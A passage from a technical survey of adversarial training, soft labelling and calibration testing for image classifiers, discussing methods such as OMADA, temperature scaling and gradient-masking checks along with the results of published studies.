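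The benefit carried over to the original photographs, which may lie outside the generator's range. Compared with pixel training, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.3% under fog, from 39.7% to 48.4% under L2 attacks, and from 71.1% to 74.7% without an attack. (The paper also lists L1 attacks on the photographs, but for all four adversarially trained classifiers those figures are identical to the ones for generated images, which looks like a copying error.)

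None of these results shows what the classifier does with an ambiguous image, and the one-hot labels in both terms still train it to be certain of the original class.

### Hard labels on diffusion images

Stutz and colleagues expected on-manifold training to become more useful as generators improved. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of this because its classifiers distinguish real photographs from generated images. Every image from the generator is fake, so changing the latent cannot make the label wrong.

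Researchers kept the text prompt and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fixed and adjusted only the starting noise until a fake-image detector gave the image less than a 50% probability of being fake. Many of these attacks succeeded within about ten steps. The researchers collected 6,000 of these images, six for each of 1,000 prompts, and added them to the training data with the label "fake".

Their best detector builds on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Its average accuracy over eight generators rose from 79.2% to 94.6%, although its training fakes came from only one of them. Fine-tuning the same network on pixel attacks gave at most 83.5%. This supports the link between on-manifold robustness and generalisation, in this case to images from generators not used in training.

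The gain depended heavily on the network. A ResNet-50's average accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 74.1%, and its accuracy on images from the generator used in training fell from 99.3% to 84.1%. The best detector recognised only 34% of the fakes in Chameleon, a collection of images found in the wild.

For ordinary object classes, the prompt can supply the label, but the label is then less certain. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, train a classifier entirely on generated images. Whenever its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving, they generate more images and steer them towards ones that leave the classifier uncertain. At each denoising step, they add the gradient of the classifier's entropy to the diffusion model's noise estimate:

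$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) + \omega\, \nabla_{x_t} H\big(C(\hat x_0)\big)$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the current estimate of the finished image, $H$ is the entropy, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the steering. A picture made from the prompt "school bus" keeps that label no matter how unsure the classifier is.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 400,000 images made this way worked as well for training as 3 million made in advance without steering. Stronger steering improved accuracy up to a point and then lowered it, which the researchers attribute to harmful outliers. Some of these outliers may no longer clearly show the prompted class, in which case the hard label trains the classifier to make confident predictions on ambiguous images.

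Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also found that images were often easier for earlier versions of the classifier than for the version in use when the images were added to the training set. Different images become hard as the boundary moves, so a set made once at the start gradually becomes less useful.

In face recognition, where every person is a class, a blend can also get its own class. *AugGen* (2025) treats images generated between two identities as a new person and finds that adding them improves recognition. *ScoreMix* (2025) reports that its blends confuse the original classifier because they lie near the boundary between their two sources, not because the images are poor. This approach doesn't carry over to tasks with a fixed set of classes, such as digit recognition, where a blend of "4" and "9" isn't a new digit.

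### Soft labels along a path between classes

Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019), in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, generate ambiguous images on purpose and label them with probabilities. Their method, OMADA, has five steps:

1. Train an encoder and a decoder on the data, together with a latent classifier $c$ that predicts an image's class from its latent code. Training the three jointly gathers the codes of each class into a cluster.
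2. Take the code $z$ of a training image and choose another class $t$ as the target.
3. Move the code towards the target with 1,000 steps of PGD that lower $-\ln c_t(z+\delta)$. There is no limit on the distance.
4. Pick points along the path, decode each into an image, and label it with the probabilities that the latent classifier gives its code.
5. Train a separate image classifier on batches that are half real images with one-hot labels and half generated images with soft labels.

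The path tends to run through the gaps between clusters, because entering a third class's cluster would lower the target's probability. It therefore passes through more ambiguous images than a straight line between two codes would.

Mixup, an older way to make soft labels, averages both the pixels and the labels of two training images. If $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the one-hot labels, the new image and label are

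$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde q = \lambda q_i + (1-\lambda) q_j$$

A mixup image often looks like a double exposure, and its label may not match what the image shows. Patel and colleagues blend a "5" with a "2" and get something like an "8", but mixup gives "8" zero probability because it uses only the labels of the two starting images. The latent classifier can give probability to any class.

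The next table shows how the choice of label affected two networks on CIFAR-10. "Hardened" labels put all the probability on the class the latent classifier rates most likely, and "uniform" labels give every class 10%. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Label on the generated images | DenseNet: calibration error / accuracy | Wide ResNet: calibration error / accuracy |
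|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 0.0319 / 92.8% | 0.0341 / 91.6% |
| Soft | 0.0138 / 94.5% | 0.0208 / 95.8% |
| Hardened | 0.0058 / 93.7% | 0.0172 / 95.2% |
| Uniform | 0.0260 / 93.9% | 0.0274 / 95.4% |

Soft labels cut DenseNet's calibration error by more than half and raised its accuracy by 1.8 points. Hardened labels cut the error further, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with soft labels on DenseNet and 0.6 points lower on Wide ResNet. Patel and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous images alone are enough to improve confidence, while the soft labels help accuracy. When they chose mostly high-entropy points from each path, hardening the labels slightly raised calibration error on both networks.

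The calibration result is a poor reason for using hardened labels to stop the classifier from labeling nearly identical images very differently. Calibration error is averaged over ordinary test photographs, few of which are ambiguous. Near the latent classifier's boundary, hardening gives opposite one-hot labels to two nearly identical images with probabilities of 51/49 and 49/51. Training on those labels would teach the classifier to make the same abrupt changes that the pair search finds.

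Soft labels avoid this as long as the latent classifier changes gradually. But the latent classifier also learns from one-hot labels, and few training codes lie between the clusters, so it can be too steep for the same reasons as an image classifier. Patel and colleagues also generate all the images in advance, using the latent classifier. The image classifier can still jump at points the paths didn't cover, whereas the pair search looks for such jumps in the classifier being trained.

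On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling alone mostly gave a lower calibration error than OMADA alone, and combining the two gave the lowest. On CIFAR-100, OMADA alone was similar to temperature scaling or often better. Unlike OMADA, temperature scaling can't improve accuracy.

### Where the probabilities come from

Label smoothing is the easiest way to make soft labels, and it needs no ambiguous images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as moving a small share of the probability, typically 10%, from the correct class to all classes equally. With ten classes, the correct one gets 91% and each of the others 1%. Label smoothing reduces overconfidence in general, but it gives a clear "4" the same label as a "4" that could be a "9", so the labels carry no information about which images are ambiguous.

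In *SCALE*, Liu and Hassanpour (2026) tested whether soft labels work better than hard ones. They took the most typical examples of two kinds of bowel polyp and mixed their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a fixed network computes from each image. They gave each mixture a soft label based on its proportions. Seven pathologists had labelled every test image, and the pathologists had split four to three on 164 images. On those images, label smoothing reduced calibration error by 20.8%, training on the artificial mixtures by 29.2%, and training on labels based on the pathologists' actual agreement by 35.2%.

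Graded labels therefore gave most of the benefit of expert answers, at least on this dataset. The reported errors on the split cases, 0.191 before and 0.135 after, make the remaining problem look larger than it is, because with 164 images in 15 groups, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an error of roughly 0.1 by chance if its predictions covered the whole scale evenly.

Diffusion models can mix classes in realistic images instead of embeddings. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, keep the starting noise fixed and gradually change the class condition, so that a cat turns into a dog in the same place and pose. The mixing proportion can be a poor soft label because an image's appearance doesn't change in step with it. In Hu and colleagues' duck-and-rabbit experiment, the curve for human answers at a typical guidance setting implies that about nine in ten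 people would call a 60% rabbit mixture a rabbit, so a label of 60% would be far too uncertain.

Luo and colleagues therefore relabel the images using CLIP. They compute how far an image's CLIP features lie along the line between the two classes' typical features, as a fraction $\lambda_E$, and convert that into a probability:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\lambda_E - 1/2)}}$$

They report better calibration than earlier methods. But the label depends strongly on the scaling factor $s$. An image with $\lambda_E = 0.6$ gets a label of 62% if $s$ is 5 and 88% if $s$ is 20. Even if CLIP orders the images sensibly, its scores may not match how certain a person would be, so human answers to a sample of the images would be a sound way to choose $s$.

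Soft labels can also compensate for a generator that draws the wrong thing. In *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025), classifiers trained on generated pet photographs scored about 3% with hard labels and about 80% with soft labels from another classifier. Guessing among the dataset's 37 breeds would also score about 3%. The paper attributes the improvement to soft labels conveying how similar the classes are. Another likely reason for such a large gap is that many pictures didn't show the breed they were labeled with. Soft labels help in this way only if the classifier that produces them is reliable on such images. If it has the steep jumps of the CelebA classifier, its soft labels will have them too.

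### Choosing a method for three cases

Take an ambiguous digit that 60% of people read as "4" and 40% as "9". A classifier that fitted its label exactly would give one of these outputs:

| Label | "4" | "9" | Each other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Label smoothing | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Human answers | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Only the human answers give the right result. A few answers per image are enough, as in variMNIST, because cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on individual answers, with six "4"s for every four "9"s, has the same average loss as training on a 60/40 label. When human answers are too expensive, OMADA is the next best choice if its latent classifier agrees reasonably well with people on a small sample. The pair-consistency term can supplement either method, since it searches for jumps between the labelled images.

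A clear digit near a classifier's decision boundary needs a hard label. For example, 97% of people might read an image as a "4" while the classifier gives 52% to "4" and 48% to "9". The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for "4" is the classifier's output minus the label, which is −0.48 with a hard label. If OMADA's latent classifier is also unsure and labels the image 55% "4", the derivative is only −0.03, so the correction is 16 times weaker. On-manifold adversarial training with a generator for "4"s alone suits this case best. If an attacker may also change pixels, dual manifold training covers both pixel changes and changes made through the generator.

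If the generator is poor, no labelling method is reliable, because the image may not show a digit at all. Human answers don't solve this. Wei and colleagues point out that earlier methods often produced images people couldn't recognise, which led to nearly random answers. A soft label based on such answers would make the image seem truly ambiguous.

A better method is to search for the small shift, shear, rotation or change of size that makes a real image hardest to classify, then train on the changed image with its original label. Stutz and colleagues found that this restored the gain in accuracy on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where learned generators had fallen short, and that it worked better than random changes of the same kind. The changes must still be small enough to preserve the class, since a "6" turned upside down is a "9".

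## Testing whether the new uncertainty is justified

A classifier can become less certain near its decision boundary simply by becoming less certain about everything, so its new uncertainty is justified only if that uncertainty depends on the image. Confidence should be low on images whose labels people disagree about, stay high on images whose labels they agree about, and change little between two images that look the same. These properties should also hold for images from other generators and under attacks that the classifier did not train on. Five tests check these properties, and each detects a different mistake.

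### Temperature scaling as a control

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a single number, the temperature. This changes the classifier's confidence but not its labels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this method was often the most effective way to calibrate a trained network. The usual approach is to choose the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out labelled images.

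A close pair with "male" probabilities of 99% and 1% has a KL divergence of 4.50. The log-odds are 4.60 and −4.60. Dividing them by a temperature of 5 gives 0.92 and −0.92, so the probabilities become 71% and 29% and the divergence falls to 0.39. The classifier still gives the two faces different labels, and the scaling used no information about either face. The same scaling also lowers the classifier's confidence in an unmistakable face from 99.9% to 80%.

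Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature increases the entropy of the output, and that among all outputs with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is closest to the original in KL divergence. Temperature scaling is therefore a good control for retraining, which has to achieve more than this minimal change to show that the new uncertainty is justified.

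For the CelebA classifier, the fall in mean KL divergence from 2.47 to 0.08 is weak evidence that the new uncertainty is justified, because a temperature of about 7 would have the same effect on a pair at 94% and 6%. The flip rate is better evidence. On the pairs found against the original classifier, temperature scaling would have left it at 57%, but retraining lowered it to 18%, so retraining must have moved the decision boundary relative to many of these images.

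But moving the boundary doesn't necessarily improve the uncertainty. The search chose those pairs to lie on either side of the original classifier's boundary, and almost any other classifier would have its boundary somewhere else. To measure this effect, one could train a second ordinary classifier from different random starting weights and run it on the same pairs. If its flip rate were also about 18%, the fall would not be due to the pair term.

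A new search, which adapts to the retrained classifier, had a flip rate of 22%. But low confidence can also hinder the search by giving the distance penalty more relative weight. At a temperature of 5, the objective for the example pair falls from 1.92 to 0.37. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that extremely high or low confidence similarly disrupted attacks on text classifiers and made the classifiers look robust, even when the confidence came only from temperature scaling.

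A fairer comparison would fit a temperature to each classifier on the same held-out photographs before running the search on both. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) similarly uses temperature scaling to remove differences in overall confidence that can hide other trends in calibration. If the retrained face classifier still had a lower flip rate and KL divergence, a general loss of confidence could not explain the improvement.

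### Searching with a different generator

Jalal and colleagues used the same face generator to retrain the classifier and to test it, so the classifier may have adapted to that generator's peculiarities. The pair term in the training objective uses only generated images, and the classification loss uses only photographs. A network that can tell the two apart could lower both terms without learning which faces are ambiguous, by giving every generated face a 50% probability of "male" and staying confident about photographs.

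The retrained classifier doesn't treat all generated faces alike, which would be the extreme form of this shortcut. In one published result, the projection filter replaced each photograph with a generated image, and the classifier labelled 90% of those images correctly. But it could have reached that accuracy with only 51% confidence in each correct label. Comparing its average confidence on the photographs and on their projections would show whether it is less certain merely because an image is generated.

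A second generator can reveal subtler forms of the problem. One could train a VAE or a diffusion model on the same photographs and use it to repeat the pair search against both the original and the retrained classifier. The original classifier provides the baseline, because close pairs may be easier to find with one generator than another. If the flip rate with the new generator fell only from 50% to 45% after retraining, most of the improvement from 57% to 22% would be specific to the old generator. A fall from 50% to 20% would show that the improvement carries over.

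This mistake is less likely in the digit experiment. Its close pairs also came from a single generator, but Jalal and colleagues measured the classifier's robustness on real MNIST digits.

### Calibration on ordinary and boundary images

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the average confidence:

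$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a classifier has 85% confidence on a bin of 100 images and labels 70 of them correctly, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points. The formula weights each gap by the number of images in the bin.

Neural networks are often so confident that, with equal-width bins, most images fall into the top bin and the others are nearly empty. The adaptive calibration error puts the same number of images in each bin and takes the plain average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Patel and colleagues chose it for OMADA because it depends less on the choice of bins and on the network's accuracy. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) also found that measures with adaptive bins ranked calibration methods more consistently than measures with equal-width bins. *A Note on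 "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that the original version also averages over all classes. Patel and colleagues use only the predicted class, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

Overall accuracy and expected calibration error can both look good even when the classifier's decision boundary is bad. Suppose a test set has 9,800 clear images and 200 ambiguous ones, and the classifier is 99% confident about all of them. It is right on 99.9% of the clear images and 55% of the ambiguous ones. Its overall accuracy is then 99.0%, and its expected calibration error is almost zero. On the ambiguous images alone, the calibration error is 44 percentage points.

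Adaptive bins don't help here, because every image has the same confidence and the ambiguous ones are scattered among the clear ones. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues describe for high-risk uses, is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, and it would also be close to zero for the same reason.

Boundary images therefore need their own calibration test, with human answers as labels. The images must not be selected using the classifier under test, because choosing ones it got confidently wrong would make it look overconfident even if it was good in general. It is safer to select images that people disagree about or that lie at the boundaries of other classifiers.

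A classifier can be calibrated without being useful. If people call half of the boundary faces male, a classifier that gives every one of them a 50% probability of being male is calibrated on those faces, even though it can't tell which ones people call male.

### Comparing the output with human answers

Comparing outputs with human answers image by image catches this mistake. Let $h_i$ be the shares of people who choose each class for image $i$, and $p_i$ the classifier's probabilities. The average divergence from the human answers is

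$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(h_i\,\|\,p_i)$$

Suppose 90% of people label each face in one half of a boundary set as male, and 10% label each face in the other half as male. A classifier that outputs 50% for every face is calibrated, but its divergence from the human shares is 0.37, compared with zero for a classifier that matches them.

This measure also shows whether a classifier splits its probability between the right classes. If people read a digit as either "4" or "9", an output divided evenly between "4" and "7" may have the right entropy, but it has a large divergence because it gives almost no probability to "9".

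CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019, makes such a comparison possible for ordinary photographs. It has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. People agree on most of these images, so an average over the whole set can hide errors on the ambiguous ones, as calibration error can. The images on which people disagree therefore need a separate score. The labels are also only a sample of opinion. If 60% of all people would call an image a cat, the share among 50 people could easily be about 53% or 67%.

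The same idea applies to harder images, such as the variMNIST digits and the polyp images labeled by seven pathologists. After one network was fine-tuned on variMNIST, the rank correlation between its entropy and human entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.74. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change this correlation, because it keeps the images in the same order of uncertainty. With ten digits it can change the order somewhat, but a rise this large would be hard to produce by lowering confidence on every image. The correlation measures whether a classifier is uncertain about the right images but not whether it is uncertain by the right amount, which the divergence measures.

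Human answers also make a stricter temperature test possible. One could fit a temperature to the original classifier on half of the human-labelled boundary images, then compare the adjusted classifier with the retrained one on the other half. If both diverged equally from the human answers, adjusting a single number, the temperature, would have worked as well as retraining.

### Stronger attacks and gradient masking

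PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails if the gradient doesn't point towards a successful attack, a problem called gradient masking. A classifier that masks its gradients can score well under PGD even though it has adversarial examples nearby. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: the gradient may be missing or wrong, it may vary randomly, or it may vanish or explode in a very deep computation.

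One warning sign is that attacks barely become more successful when they are allowed to change the image more. The MNIST classifier retrained on close pairs shows this sign. An L2 distance of 1.5 allows an attack to turn two black pixels completely white, and a distance of 2.5 allows six. Yet raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 reduced the classifier's accuracy under PGD only from 96.3% to 95.2%. Using 100 steps instead of 40 made almost no difference. That could mean that PGD had already found the most harmful changes, but extra steps would also make no difference if the gradients were useless.

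The training method gives a more specific reason to doubt the robustness. The cross-entropy in its pair step rewards confident agreement, and the loss gradient that PGD follows almost vanishes at extreme confidence. If the pair steps made the classifier extremely confident, they could have hindered PGD without improving robustness. PGD results alone can't distinguish this from real robustness, which is also possible because changing six pixels is often not enough to turn one digit into another.

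Several other attacks would help:

- **An attack on the logits.** It maximises the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, which doesn't flatten out as confidence approaches 100%. Jalal and colleagues used this loss themselves to break Defense-GAN.
- **A gradient-free attack.** The Square attack, for example, tries random changes within the permitted distance and needs only the classifier's outputs.
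- **A transfer attack.** It computes adversarial digits against another network, such as the PGD-trained one, and tests them on the retrained classifier.
- **An attack with no distance limit.** It could replace a "3" with a real "7", so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack isn't working properly.

A digit should count as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack within the distance limit. The published MNIST table covers only PGD, so 96.3% is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy under attacks of that size. That upper limit isn't enough to support the paper's claim to have the most robust known MNIST classifier. Jalal and colleagues released their code and trained models, so others can test further attacks without repeating the training.

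Gradient masking can also distort tests of uncertainty. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) measured how far small pixel changes could raise or lower the entropy of the predictions of 15 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. The range averaged 0.15 for the classifier that seemed to resist these changes best and 0.34 for the next best. But the top classifier has a type of architecture that tends to mask gradients, and its lowest known accuracy under attack comes from a transfer attack, so Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable.

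*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that attacks can also make confidence scores unreliable without changing accuracy, even in classifiers trained to resist ordinary attacks. For example, an attacker could try to raise a classifier's confidence that an ambiguous face is male from a justified 55% to an unjustified 99%. The usual robustness score wouldn't reflect this, because the label stays the same.

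### Confidence after adversarial training

Adversarial training on pixel attacks generally makes classifiers less confident. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust classifiers with ordinary versions of the same networks. The robust classifiers were consistently less overconfident, meaning that their average confidence on wrong predictions was lower. Raising the softmax temperature would also lower that average, so this result doesn't show whether the robust classifiers are better calibrated or just less confident in all their predictions.

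Their test of whether confidence separates right from wrong predictions is more informative, because lowering confidence everywhere does little to improve that separation. On ordinary CIFAR images, confidence separated the two about equally well on average for robust and ordinary classifiers. Under PGD, the robust classifiers' confidence still helped identify errors, while the ordinary classifiers were more confident when wrong than when right. Adversarial training therefore made confidence more informative under the kind of attack used in training, but not on ordinary images.

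Grabinski and colleagues also report an average calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers on unaltered images, against 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 figure is implausible as a standard calibration error, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 5 points on average.

Ledda and colleagues used a signed calibration error, which shows whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. On unaltered images, 14 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and 7 of 8 robust ImageNet classifiers were underconfident. The table shows approximately how many points higher accuracy was than confidence for five of these classifiers, with negative numbers meaning overconfidence. The attacks changed pixels by at most 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

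| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Gap, no attack | Gap, attack raising confidence | Gap, attack lowering confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86% | 39 | 29 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 93% | 27 | 20 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87% | 9 | −6 | 22 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 79% | 16 | 7 | 27 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 63% | 6 | −20 | 20 |

(The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign, but a classifier with 86% accuracy can't be overconfident by 39 points.) The WideResNet's average confidence on unaltered images is about 66%, much closer to its 71% accuracy under attack than to its 93% accuracy without an attack.

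A theorem in the same paper helps to explain this timidity. Suppose the true probability of one of two classes is $z$, and an attack can shift the classifier's output by $\beta$ in either direction. The output that minimises the loss under attack is

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, a true probability of 95% gives an output of 77%, 60% gives 56%, and 50% stays at 50%. Confidence falls most on clear images, where high confidence is justified. Ledda and colleagues caution that the theorem covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

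Other studies disagree about whether calibration improves overall. *Soften to Defend* (2024) finds that adversarial training improves calibration on unaltered images, but that calibration error on attacked images rises quickly as training continues. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration error across 326 ImageNet classifiers. In a direct comparison, 11 adversarially trained classifiers had slightly higher calibration error than their ordinary counterparts, though the evidence for a difference was weak. Replacing overconfidence with underconfidence can leave the average error unchanged, which may explain part of the disagreement.

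Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that underconfidence has received much less attention than overconfidence. They search for images on which a classifier is underconfident and add them to its training. A temperature below 1 is a simpler remedy when a classifier is generally underconfident, but it would also raise confidence on truly ambiguous images.

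The retrained face classifier trained on close pairs instead of labelled pixel attacks, so these results don't show that it is underconfident. The pair term penalises differences between outputs, so it has little effect on the output for a clear face whose neighbours all get the same confident output. The classifier labels 97% of ordinary photographs correctly. If its average confidence on them is also about 97%, its new uncertainty is concentrated on unusual faces. An average of 70% would mean that retraining had made it underconfident about faces in general.
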